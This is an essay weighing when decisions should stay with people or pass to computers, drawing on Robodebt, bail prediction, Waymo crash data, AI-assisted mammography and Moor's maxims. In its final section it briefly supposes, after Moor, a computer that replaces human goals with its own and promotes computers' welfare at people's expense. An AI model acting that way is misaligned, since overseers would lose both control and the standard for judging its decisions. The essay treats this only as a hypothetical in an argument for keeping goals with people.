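In both studies people read about imaginary cases, and someone facing prison might feel differently. Surveys also can't settle what people are owed. Front Porch Republic mentions a 2022 study in which 55 percent of participants preferred therapy from an AI. That result would not have changed Weizenbaum's mind, because he thought people might learn to prefer less than they deserve. But if most patients don't find machine therapy insulting, anyone who wants to forbid it on grounds of respect has to explain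 what those patients are missing.

### The case against a right to a human decision

European data protection law already has a limited rule of this kind. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when they explicitly consent. Susienka wants a moral right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and would leave its exact limits to public debate. She lists the legal scholar Aziz Huq among its advocates, but Huq argues against a general right in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020).

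Huq examines four possible grounds for a right to a human decision and concludes that none justifies a general right. The first is accuracy across the whole population, which favours human decisions only where people are more accurate than machines. The second is that individuals have an interest in taking part and in hearing reasons. The third is that the state should give each person a reasoned decision about their own case. The fourth is that machine decisions may harm people other than those they concern.

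Instead, he proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which people could enforce in court. Roughly, this would require a system to be accurate and its makers to deal properly with problems such as discrimination and invasions of privacy. If a program wrongly classed a woman as a fraud risk, this right might help her more than a tired official who glances at her file and agrees with the program.

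Huq's proposal works well for decisions that people mainly want to be correct, such as whether someone has paid enough tax. It fits sentencing less well, because a defendant may want a person to judge him as well as wanting the result to be correct. But this only supports a right to a human decision when the decision expresses blame, which is much narrower than a right to one whenever the stakes are high. A large tax bill, for example, can ruin someone without expressing blame.

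### Rules that do not fit the case

Another reason to keep people involved, even in ordinary decisions, is that they can make an exception when a rule doesn't fit the case. In Book V, chapter 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that laws have to be general, but that no general statement is right about every case. When a law gives the wrong result in a case its author did not foresee, he says, the fault lies in the variety of human affairs, not in the law or the lawmaker. Equity, for him, means correcting the law by deciding the case as the lawmaker would have if he had known about it. He compares this to the flexible lead rule that builders on Lesbos used to fit the shape of the stone.

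In *Can Computers Decide what is Right and Wrong?*, Palme (1997) imagines a car that will not start if the driver has drunk too much. John has a heart attack at a remote cottage, and the only person who can drive him to hospital is Mary, who has had slightly too much to drink. The car does not start, and John dies. A police officer who stopped Mary on the road would probably have let her go on, or driven John to hospital himself.

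Programmers could add an exception for medical emergencies, but Palme warns that each exception makes a program more complicated and may introduce new errors. He once saw a man open a door with his keycard, drop the card, and bend down to pick it up while the door closed in front of him. The system would not open the door again, apparently because it had recorded him as already being on the other side. Whoever wrote that rule was probably trying to detect forged cards.

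Palme suggests letting drivers contact the emergency services, who could send a code to unlock the car. That would not have helped Mary, because in his example the cottage has no telephone or mobile reception. She would need the override button that some of these devices have, which lets a driver start the car at once, though she must explain why afterwards.

Moor gives a reason to have no override. Suppose computers drove much more safely than people, and accidents rose sharply whenever people overrode them. It would then be better to make overriding practically impossible, even if this occasionally caused a death that a human driver would have prevented. Whether Mary should have her button depends on how many drunk drivers would press it without an emergency. Requiring them to explain themselves afterwards would deter some, but drunk people are bad at considering later consequences.

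Organisations depend on people making small exceptions to the rules. Workers sometimes protest by following every rule exactly instead of striking, and Palme notes that this can bring a business to a standstill. In 1978 he ran one of Sweden's first electronic bulletin boards. The authorities first banned it, then allowed it on condition that nobody wrote about politics or religion. The users discussed both anyway, and nobody prosecuted them. If a program had enforced the condition, it could have deleted every such message as it arrived.

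### Officials who refuse an order

An official who bends a rule for one applicant usually stays within what his superiors would accept, but sometimes he refuses what they want. The essay on Neon Vagabond argues that officials can complain, strike, leak documents or quietly disobey because they care about things besides their orders. It adds that machines have only the values their designers give them, so replacing officials with machines centralises power and removes a source of relief.

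On 9 November 1989, for example, crowds gathered at the Bornholmer Strasse crossing in East Berlin after a muddled announcement about travel. Harald Jäger, the officer in charge, could not get clear instructions from his superiors and eventually opened the gate on his own authority, whereas an automatic gate that needed a signal from headquarters would have stayed shut.

The number of people involved also affects whether an unlawful decision is exposed. A minister who wants to evict 10,000 families unlawfully may need 300 officials to prepare the papers. If each has a 1 percent chance of going to the press, and they act independently, the chance that at least one does so is about 95 percent. If a program prepares the papers and only five people run it, the chance falls to about 5 percent. Real officials influence one another, so the exact figures mean little, but a leak is clearly less likely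 with five people than with 300.

The ability to disobey can also serve prejudice. Until the 1960s, registrars in some southern American states could decide whether an applicant had explained a passage of the state constitution well enough to vote. They used this discretion to reject Black applicants and accept white ones. In 2015 Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, refused to issue marriage licences after the Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples could marry. A program that issued a licence to every eligible couple would have been better for the couples she turned away.

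In 2005 the Supreme Court gave federal judges more discretion by making the sentencing guidelines advisory instead of mandatory. Crystal Yang found in *Free at Last?* (2015) that the gap between Black and white defendants' sentences then grew by almost two months. Sonja Starr and Marit Rehavi (2013), who used a different method and also examined prosecutors' choices, found no evidence that the ruling had widened the gap. It is therefore uncertain how much harm this increase in discretion did.

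One compromise would be to let officials depart from a rule only in a person's favour. An official could cancel a penalty but not increase it, and would have to record why. This would protect people from spiteful officials, but officials could still favour their friends. The compromise works better for penalties than for scarce goods, because a housing office cannot move one applicant up the list without moving another down.

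### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows what can happen when a government takes people out of a decision. People on benefits had to report their income every fortnight, and their benefit depended on what they earned in that fortnight. But the tax office often had only a total for the year or for a period of work longer than a fortnight. To look for overpayments, the scheme spread that total evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what people had reported.

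This gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits do not. Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and receives $500 in benefits each fortnight for the second half. In that half she truthfully reports earning nothing. Averaging gives her an income of $1,000 in every fortnight of the year. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $150, the program will calculate that she was overpaid by $425 each fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, that comes to a debt of $5,525, although she owes nothing. (The benefit rates in this example are simplified.)

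Officials had sometimes used averaging before, but they had also investigated discrepancies and could ask employers for payslips. They handled around 20,000 cases a year. Once the process went online in 2016, the government sent up to 20,000 letters a week. Recipients had to explain the discrepancy themselves, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. If they did not respond or could not find the records, the system often relied on the average. The government added a 10 percent recovery fee to many of the debts.

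In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. It announced refunds in 2020 and later settled a class action. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The settlement included A$112 million in compensation. In 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

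A Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. It described the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law, but the proposal ministers approved in 2015 did not mention that the law would have to change. The commission heard from mothers whose sons had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. In a sealed chapter, it referred several people for possible civil or criminal proceedings. Its 57 recommendations included making automated decisions easy for people to challenge and letting experts examine the rules behind them.

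Robodebt supports the argument for exceptions. An official who phoned the woman in the example would have learned within minutes that she had lost her job. The new system replaced checks that let someone notice when the rule did not fit, and made 433,000 people responsible for noticing it themselves.

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in the department, warned senior managers in 2017 that the scheme was treating people wrongly, but it continued for more than two years. Officials who can see a mistake also need the power to stop it. People, not a computer, proposed, approved and defended the averaging rule, some of them after lawyers had warned that it was unlawful. The case therefore does not support the idea that human officials will refuse bad orders if they can.

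### Whether language models follow rules perfectly

Robodebt applied a fixed rule to everyone, as the essay on Neon Vagabond expects machines to do. Language models instead learn from huge amounts of human writing, without anyone writing a rule for each answer. They might therefore be able to recognise exceptions, or be swayed by sympathy as people are.

Eric Posner and Shivam Saran tested this in *Judge AI* (2025) by repeating an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had run with American federal judges. The judges had considered an appeal by a defendant whom an international court had convicted of war crimes. Spamann and Klöhn varied whether the defendant came across as sympathetic or unsympathetic, which should have made no legal difference, and whether the lower court's decision agreed or conflicted with a precedent. Each judge saw one of the four resulting versions of the case.

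Sympathy for the defendant influenced the 31 judges in the comparison, but the precedent had no detectable effect on them. When Posner and Saran gave the case to OpenAI's GPT-4o, the precedent strongly affected the model and sympathy hardly affected it at all, much like the law students in a similar experiment. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting the model to behave more like the judges, but none worked.

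A follow-up paper, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), gave a newer model, GPT-5, a dispute about which state's law should apply after a car accident. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, compared with about half of the 61 federal judges given the same problem in an earlier study. Some other models did much worse, though more recent ones generally did better. These results may not hold for models released since then.

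These experiments suggest that language models can be more rigid than judges, even though nobody programmed them with fixed rules. Whether this is a fault depends on why the judges departed from the law. Some may have been trying to be fair where the rule gave a bad result, as Aristotle recommended, and others may have made a mistake. In the war crimes case, the judges' written reasons did not mention the defendant's personal characteristics, so neither a defendant who benefited nor one who came across badly could tell from them whether the judges had been merciful or biased.

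Language models do not always follow rules either. The models that ranked homeless households in St. Louis often gave different rankings when Pokharel and colleagues repeated the procedure. A model can also misread an instruction, or someone can persuade it not to follow one.

Models can also refuse. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that describes how it wants its Claude models to behave. It wants them to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. *Against Moral Deference* (Yang, 2026), an essay in Boston College's undergraduate philosophy journal, considers future machines that could choose their own ethical standards. It suggests that if they could not refuse a task, this might be because their designers would not let them, rather than because machines are incapable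 of refusing.

Machines can sometimes disobey, but replacing officials with them still raises a worry about power. The officials in a large department have different upbringings, friends and beliefs, and nobody chose what each of them would refuse to do. If the department replaces them with 1,000 copies of one model, the copies will tend to refuse the same things, and the model's maker will have tried to determine what those are. If the maker gets something wrong or gives in to a government, all the copies could fail together. Using models from several companies would help somewhat, but keeping some officials who can see the cases and talk to the public would help more.

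### Psychotherapy in Illinois

In August 2025 Illinois answered Weizenbaum's question about psychiatrists with a law. The Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act forbids anyone to offer therapy in the state, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling, and for some supporting tasks such as preparing notes. They need the client's written consent to record or transcribe a session for these supporting tasks.

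Under the act, therapists may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect their emotions or mental states. AI may draft a treatment plan only if a professional reviews and approves it. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy.

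This comes close to the line Weizenbaum drew. A computer may handle the tasks around the conversation, but a person has to conduct it. However, the act's stated purpose is to protect people from unqualified providers and to make sure licensed professionals deliver their care. That is closer to McCarthy's concern with safety and efficacy than to Weizenbaum's concern with respect. Legislators who cared only about safety could have allowed any program that passed a good enough trial, but the act has no such provision.

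The Illinois act also does not cover much of what troubled Weizenbaum about ELIZA. His colleagues were not receiving therapy when they confided in it. The act prevents a company from selling a chatbot conversation as therapy, but anyone in Illinois can still tell a general-purpose chatbot about their divorce every night.

The act does not let clients waive the rule. Susienka would let people who distrust human judges choose a computer, and a man too ashamed to tell another person about his drinking might have a similar reason to choose a machine therapist. The state can reasonably refuse him for now if the rule is meant to keep him safe while there is little evidence about machine therapy, just as it would refuse him an untested drug. But if the rule is meant to ensure that another person treats him with respect, it is less clear why he should not be free to decline that.

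## When a computer decides better than a person

The strongest objection to the limiting claim is that if a computer would make a decision better than a person, leaving it to a person harms somebody, and in medicine or on the roads that somebody may die. For example, if somebody built a program that cured more patients than human therapists do, the Illinois act would leave people ill who could have recovered.

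### Moor's three maxims

Moor calls three sensible-sounding general rules for limiting computers "dubious maxims". For each, he gives a case in which people would do better to break it.

The first maxim is that computers should never make decisions that people want to make. Moor answers with the example of a computer whose diagnoses save many more lives than physicians' do. His argument is most convincing when the person who wants to decide is not the one at risk, as with a physician who may endanger her patients by insisting on making every diagnosis herself. His example does not show that anyone may stop a patient from choosing his own treatment, because that patient mostly risks his own life.

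The second maxim is that computers should never make decisions that people can make more competently. Moor's counterexamples are dull or dangerous jobs, such as some factory work and long space flights, where sparing people can justify somewhat worse decisions. Suppose inspectors who climb into chemical tanks find 98 of every 100 cracks, and a robot finds 95. A company might reasonably send the robot if the fumes make inspectors ill and a missed crack only means a later repair. The same reasoning can favour people over computers, since a defendant's wish to have a person judge him may also justify some loss of accuracy.

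The third maxim is that computers should never make decisions that people cannot override. Moor argues against it with his imagined case in which computers drive far more safely than people and accidents rise sharply whenever people override them. His argument depends on both assumptions. If people took over only when the computer was about to hit something, and were usually right, overriding it would save lives however well the computer drove.

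Moor would judge each delegation by its results rather than look for a better maxim. He would give a decision to a computer if that serves people's goals and values better than a human decision would. He also warns that a society can become less humane when people make decisions that computers should make, as well as in the reverse case.

### What 200 extra errors cost

Suppose a group of hospitals makes 10,000 decisions a year about whether patients with chest pain can go home. Physicians get 6 percent of them wrong, or 600, and a machine would get 4 percent wrong, or 400. Reserving the decision for physicians therefore produces 200 more errors every year, and some of those patients will die.

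The figure of 200 is the net reduction in mistakes. If the physicians and the machine make mistakes independently, they will both be wrong in only 24 cases (10,000 × 0.06 × 0.04). Switching to the machine would then spare 576 patients a mistake and cause a mistake in 376 cases that a physician would have got right. One of those 376 patients could complain that a person would have noticed what was wrong with her. But if the hospitals kept the physicians, 576 patients could complain that the machine would have got their cases right. As long as nobody can tell beforehand who will be in which group, every patient has reason to prefer the machine.

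That changes if the machine errs more often for some patients than for others. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 patients belong to a minority that rarely appears in the records from which the machine learned. Physicians err in 6 percent of cases for both groups. The machine errs in 3 percent of the other 9,000 cases, or 270, and in 13 percent of the minority's cases, or 130. The total is still 400, but errors among the minority have risen from 60 to 130. The hospitals would miss this if they looked only at the total. Once they broke down the results by group, they could use the machine for the 9,000 and physicians for the 1,000, and make only 330 errors.

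Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Suppose the physicians miss 100 heart attacks and needlessly admit 500 healthy patients, while the machine misses 200 heart attacks and needlessly admits 200 patients. If missing a heart attack is ten times as bad as a needless admission, the physicians' 600 errors do as much harm as 1,500 needless admissions, and the machine's 400 errors do as much as 2,200. The machine is better only if a missed heart attack is less than three times as bad as a needless admission. As with Matthias's cancer detector, engineers can often trade one kind of error for the other, but someone has to tell them how bad each kind is.

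### Formulas against experts

Psychologists were comparing people's predictions with those of simple formulas long before computers could read medical scans. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which experts and formulas had predicted the same things, such as how well students would do at college or whether prisoners on parole would reoffend. The experts weighed the information in their heads, while the formulas combined it by a fixed rule. In nearly every study, the formula did as well as the experts or better.

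Meehl knew that experts can notice things a formula leaves out. A formula might predict from a professor's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. People make the same argument for letting officials grant exceptions. But if experts noticed exceptional cases often enough, without also seeing them where there were none, they would have beaten the formulas more often.

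In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), William Grove and colleagues combined 136 such comparisons, most of them from medicine and psychology. The mechanical methods were about 10 percent more accurate on average. By one count, they clearly did better in 63 studies, the experts did better in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 65. The experts' experience made little difference.

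Consistency is probably one reason for this pattern. An expert may judge the same file differently after a bad night's sleep, whereas a formula gives the same file the same answer every time. The formula's weights also usually come from the outcomes of past cases, which many experts never learn. For example, a psychologist who advises a parole board may not hear what happened to the prisoners.

The experts did relatively worse when they had information from interviews. This counts against the idea that officials would decide better if they met the people concerned. An interview might still be worth holding because the applicant wants someone to listen to her, even if the interviewer then predicts less well.

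These studies compared predictions. People still chose what to predict, what information to collect and what to do about the answer. A formula may put a prisoner's chance of reoffending at 20 percent, but a parole board has to decide whether that is low enough to release him. Even in the 65 studies where a formula did only about as well as the experts, it would have been useful because it would have cost less.

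### Bail in New York

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied a decision with higher stakes in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They used records of about 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. A judge had to decide whether each defendant would await trial at home or in jail, and state law required judges to consider the risk that the defendant would not return to court. The researchers trained a program to predict that risk from the defendant's age, current charges and criminal record.

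They then simulated what would have happened if the courts had released defendants in order of predicted risk. With the same number in jail, failures to appear could have fallen by up to 24.7 percent. Or the courts could have jailed up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no more failures to appear. The judges' clearest mistakes seem to have been with the riskiest defendants. They released nearly half of the 1 percent whom the program rated most likely to miss court, and more than half of those released did miss it.

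These records show whether released defendants came back to court, but not what jailed defendants would have done if released. A judge may have jailed a man because he shouted in court that he would run away, and his file does not mention the shouting. If the program bases his risk on released men with similar files, its estimate will be too low, and the simulation will make the program look better than it is.

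The researchers partly solved this problem by using the fact that some judges are more lenient than others and the courts assign cases to them more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a stricter judge, with similar cases, releases 80. The program takes the lenient judge's 90 and picks the ten it rates riskiest to send to jail. That leaves 80 released defendants, as with the stricter judge, and all their outcomes are known because the lenient judge did release them. The program did better than the stricter judges in this comparison too. But the figures of 24.7 and 41.9 percent involve releasing some people whom judges jailed, so they still depend partly on estimates.

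The program also predicted only whether a defendant would miss court. A judge may release a woman because she looks after three small children, even though she is fairly likely to miss court, and in the simulation this counts as a mistake. The researchers checked some other concerns and found, for instance, that the program could keep most of its advantage while jailing no larger a share of Black and Hispanic defendants than the judges did. They could not check for every reason a judge might have had.

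Judges also can't see one kind of error in bail records. If a released defendant disappears, everyone can see that releasing him was a mistake. But if a judge jails a defendant who would have come back, nobody can ever show that the judge was wrong, even though the defendant may lose his job and his flat. This gives judges a reason to be too strict and makes it hard for them to learn from experience.

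This study was a simulation, and judges had made all the real decisions. Its results are a good reason to doubt that judges predict risk well, but a weaker reason to let a program decide who goes to jail, because a court would first have to settle how many defendants it is worth jailing to prevent one missed hearing.

### Driverless cars

The case Moor imagined now partly exists on American streets. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis without human drivers. The computer decides when to brake, turn and change lanes. Passengers choose the destination, the company chooses where and when the cars run, remote workers answer queries the software sends in unclear situations, and public authorities can withdraw their permission.

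Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They were in about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, while human drivers would have been in about 58 over the same distance. Waymo bases the human figures on police records from the same counties, gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, and adds an estimate for unreported injury crashes.

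A company has an interest in how such comparisons turn out, but an independent comparison agrees. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund, found that the driverless cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities. It counted only crashes that people would typically report to the police. The driverless cars had 64 of these, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). Human drivers would have had about 200 over the same distance, and so large a gap is very unlikely to be luck. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the cars drove about 50 million driverless miles and had 81 percent fewer injury crashes.

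Some of the benefit comes from driverless cars that have nobody in them to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined reports from all American operators of automated driving systems (ADS) and found that 52 percent of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among the crashes Jang compared, 28 percent of driverless ones and 66 percent of human-driven ones injured someone. When the driverless car had passengers, 44 percent of crashes injured someone. Empty cars therefore account for about 42 percent of the difference in how often a crash hurt someone.

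This does not explain why driverless cars crash less often. Waymo also points out that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off fell by 82 percent, as much as injury crashes did.

The cars have avoided some kinds of crash much better than others. Waymo reports 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes. A computer can look out for cross traffic, but it has less control over the driver behind. In the more serious rear-end crashes that Jang studied, other vehicles hit driverless cars about eight times as often as driverless cars hit other vehicles.

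Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) also objects that the average driver is a low standard. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so a sober and careful driver who switches to a Waymo may gain much less than the figures suggest. Waymo cannot calculate how much less, because nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover. The average is still the right comparison for a city deciding whether to allow the cars, since drunk drivers are on its roads too. But someone who wanted to ban human driving would need to show either that the computer is better than the careful drivers it would replace, or that the law cannot tell careful drivers from careless ones.

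Waymo does not yet give a separate figure for deaths. The United States has a little more than one traffic death per 100 million miles driven. At that rate, there would have been only about three deaths over the distance Waymo's cars have covered. With so few, chance could easily hide a difference between Waymo's cars and average drivers in either direction.

The comparison also leaves out freeways, where the cars have done worse. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November 2026. Three of them had driven into a stretch of road closed for construction. The department called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said these incidents involved no injuries or collisions. The cars' good record on city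 streets gave the department little evidence of how they would behave among construction workers on a freeway.

These figures support Moor's supposition that computers could drive more safely than people, at least on city streets. His third maxim also needs evidence that accidents soar when people override the computers, and nobody has shown that. In May, a couple thought they were going to die when their Waymo drove through a construction zone with police chasing it. They would surely have wanted a way to stop it. The freeway ban is also an override, because it took a decision away from the computers in thousands of cars at once, without giving passengers control of the brakes.

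### Breast screening

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray that doctors use to look for breast cancer. In a trial called MASAI, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to have either this standard reading or one with help from AI. In the AI group, a program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*.

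The program therefore decided how many radiologists would look at each mammogram, and it helped them spot cancers. But at least one radiologist read every mammogram, and people still decided which women to call back for more tests.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) give the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. This is 12 percent fewer, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The researchers therefore showed, as they had set out to, that AI did not raise the rate by 20 percent or more.

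Screening detected 80.5 percent of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8 percent in the other group. In both groups, 98.5 percent of women without cancer got a negative result. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that radiologists had 44 percent less reading to do.

According to the panel's paper, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. If the extra 1.4 would all have come to light before the next screening otherwise, interval cancers should have fallen by about the same amount, but they fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have stayed hidden for longer. Finding them early may have saved lives, or some of them might never have caused harm. The panel thinks the benefit is probably real, because most were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes.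 Only a count of deaths over many more years could settle whether it is.

Based on these results, requiring two people to read every mammogram would take nearly 80 percent more readings and find fewer cancers. It is hard to see what patients would gain from this. The trial does not show that computers could replace radiologists, because it did not test computers working alone, and how well people and machines work together is a separate question.

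### How far the argument extends

Ozzie Gooen, who works on software for making estimates, goes much further. He thinks that within about 30 years, software might be able to take over most of the decisions people now commonly make. His examples include which job to take, which health treatments to have, whether to trust a salesperson offering a home loan, and whether to move to another country.

Gooen argues that software only has to make these decisions better than people do, and people often choose badly after a great deal of worry. He admits that making any of them really well would be extremely hard. For well-read people who doubt that a program could improve on their choice of health plan, he gives the examples of an 80-year-old who has to choose one and someone who needs a doctor but has never paid attention to health science. People who no longer had to worry about which dentist to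 use would also have more time for problems that software cannot easily solve.

Gooen would start with software that only makes suggestions and catches occasional mistakes, then gradually give it more power. Someone who accepts the limiting claim could agree to the early stages, since people would still make the selections. He also sees a risk that people might lose the ability to make basic decisions, or that the world might become too complex for society to steer. He thinks the change would probably be good overall, but describes his estimates as rough and uncertain.

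His argument works well for the home loan. After a few years, anyone can compare what borrowers paid with what they would have paid elsewhere and see whether the software chose better loans. The argument works less well for moving abroad. A woman who moves to Portugal never learns how her life in Canada would have gone, and she may come to want different things because she moved. Nobody could compile a record of right and wrong answers showing that the software decided better than she would have.

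The evidence in favour of machines comes mostly from decisions like the loan. Meehl and Grove could compare experts with formulas only where somebody had recorded an outcome, so we can learn little from their results about decisions made under fuzzy standards. People may still be bad at those decisions. A careers adviser with thirty years' experience may do no better than chance, and neither she nor her clients would know. Where nobody has recorded the outcomes, anyone who wants to keep the decision human cannot claim that people decide better and needs another reason.

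A defender of the limiting claim might also deny that most of this evidence concerns judgement tasks. Passengers want to arrive safely and patients want to know whether they have cancer, so driving a taxi and reading a mammogram could both be completion tasks. This is a fair answer if she can say in advance what makes something a judgement task. Sentencing, for example, would qualify because a sentence expresses blame, however well a computer might choose one. But if she reclassifies each task as a completion task as soon as a computer does it better than a person, the limiting claim no longer rules out any use of computers that anyone would want.

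Bail is a harder case. A bail decision depends mainly on predicting what a defendant will do if released, which a program may do better than a judge. The decision is not supposed to assign blame, since no court has convicted him. Yet a defendant who is jailed loses his freedom for something he has not done and might never do, and he could reasonably want to tell a person why the prediction is wrong in his case. A court might let the program release defendants without a judge, but require a judge to hear anyone it would jail. Most low-risk defendants would then go home sooner, and judges would have more time for those who might be jailed.

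### Who had the right to decide

Being able to bring about a better result does not always give someone the right to do so. A patient may refuse an operation even if the surgeon is right that it would add ten years to the patient's life. A neighbour who drives better than you has no right to take your car keys. Being good at a decision does not give anyone the authority to make it, as Moor's own distinction between ability and power implies. People can use his results-based test to judge when they have good reason to give a computer that authority, but they must also be entitled to give it.

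A dispute of this kind arose over school buses in Austin, Texas. Drivers must by law stop when a bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that Waymo's cars received 20 citations for passing buses in the city between the start of the school year and 1 December. The school district had asked Waymo to stop running its cars there while children were getting on and off buses, until it could guarantee that the cars would obey the law. According to the district, Waymo refused. When reporters asked about the federal investigation, the company said that its cars cause far fewer injuries overall than human drivers do.

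People are not always more reliable than computers. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a Waymo with nobody in it that stopped for a school bus one morning in January 2026. Its software sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove on. Five other vehicles passed the bus while it was loading children.

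Waymo's software was still at fault in many of the other cases. The company recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 to update the software. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), federal regulators began investigating in November 2026 whether the update had worked, because most of the violations came after Waymo said it had finished installing the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

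The company's overall record may have been a good reason to keep the cars running. If its customers had switched to human drivers for two hours a day, those drivers might have injured more people than the Waymos would have. But the record covers everyone on the road, and a total can fall by 82 percent while the danger to one group rises. The district was responsible for children getting off a bus, who had not agreed to take a risk so that other people would be safer.

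Waymo could also have put safety drivers in its cars, as Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of driverless cars, notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. He asks what criteria a company should use to decide when to stop operating, once there is proof that its computer is breaking traffic laws. Waymo would have lost fares by stopping, so it was badly placed to answer that question alone. A state legislature could decide that the overall gain in safety was worth some extra risk near school buses, and parents who disagreed could vote against its members, a power they did not have over Waymo.

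## Whether goals and values can be kept for people

Crash records can show how many injuries Waymo's cars prevent, but not how much extra danger to children near school buses is acceptable in return. That depends on people's values, which Moor thinks computers should never decide. This limit is much narrower than a ban on judgement tasks. It would allow a computer to diagnose patients, sentence defendants and drive taxis if it did these things well enough and people chose its goals.

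### Moor's one prohibition

After rejecting his three maxims, Moor concludes that computers should never decide what people's basic goals and values are, or which of them matter most. His examples include promoting human life and happiness, reducing suffering, and searching for truth.

People judge a computer's decisions by how well they serve some goal. A program that prescribes drugs is good if it cures patients, and curing patients is good because it prolongs life and reduces suffering. Those are basic goals, which by definition no further goal can justify. Moor adds that people want computers to work for human ends, so they should not let a computer replace those ends with its own. He imagines a computer that promotes the welfare of computers at people's expense. If people let it change the goals, they would also lose the standard for calling its decisions bad.

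The reason to leave basic goals to people is that the goals are theirs. A man who wants to spend his life restoring boats does not have to show that he chooses his goals better than a computer would. The lack of a higher standard does not by itself favour people, because nobody could prove that a person chooses basic goals competently either.

Moor thinks his prohibition rules out very little, since basic goals stay fairly constant and people rarely decide to change them. This is plausible for the goals themselves, as people rarely have to decide whether suffering is bad. But Moor also leaves the priorities among goals to people, who have to set them all the time. A doctor who offers a dying patient a painful treatment has to weigh a longer life against less suffering. If computers may never settle such questions, the prohibition covers much of medicine, law and government. Letting computers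 settle them by following people's priorities would narrow it, but people would have to state those priorities precisely enough for a computer to follow.

### Facts for machines, values for people

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2025), in *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, similarly distinguishes decisions based on facts from decisions based on judgement. He says anyone would choose an AI that was demonstrably better than a person at diagnosing cancer from a test. But he thinks there is no single right answer about immigration policy, or about how to balance one person's right to play music against another's right to quiet. He suggests that people might work out the rules while machines apply them and send the hard cases back to people.

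One reader objected that even if driverless cars killed fewer people, a society might find those deaths less acceptable than current road deaths. Another argued that once people decide how to combine everyone's values, there probably is a best immigration policy, and AI could find it more easily than people could. Both comments suggest that a single decision can depend on both facts and values, so some decisions have to be divided between people and computers rather than assigned entirely to one or the other.

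Stephen Wolfram, a computer scientist who runs a software company, says in *AI & The Future Of Civilization* (2016) that people have been automating the execution of goals for thousands of years, but that inventing a goal has no "path to automation". He thinks goals come from a person's biology, personal history and culture. In *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* (2023), he adds that AIs running on computers have to get their goals from outside.

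Moor says computers should not choose basic goals, whereas Wolfram doubts that they can, at least in any sense that people would recognise. But even a computer that gets its goals from people may set many priorities itself. Suppose a city tells a traffic system to get people home quickly and safely. Unless the city also says how many minutes of delay it would accept to prevent one injury, the system's settings will determine that.

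The computer ethicist Deborah Johnson thinks the problem is more general. In *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'* (2025), she argues that people cannot reserve the choice of values and goals for themselves, because of the nature of values and how they are "intertwined in computer decision making". Schneier's medical example is a good test of her objection because diagnosing cancer seems purely factual.

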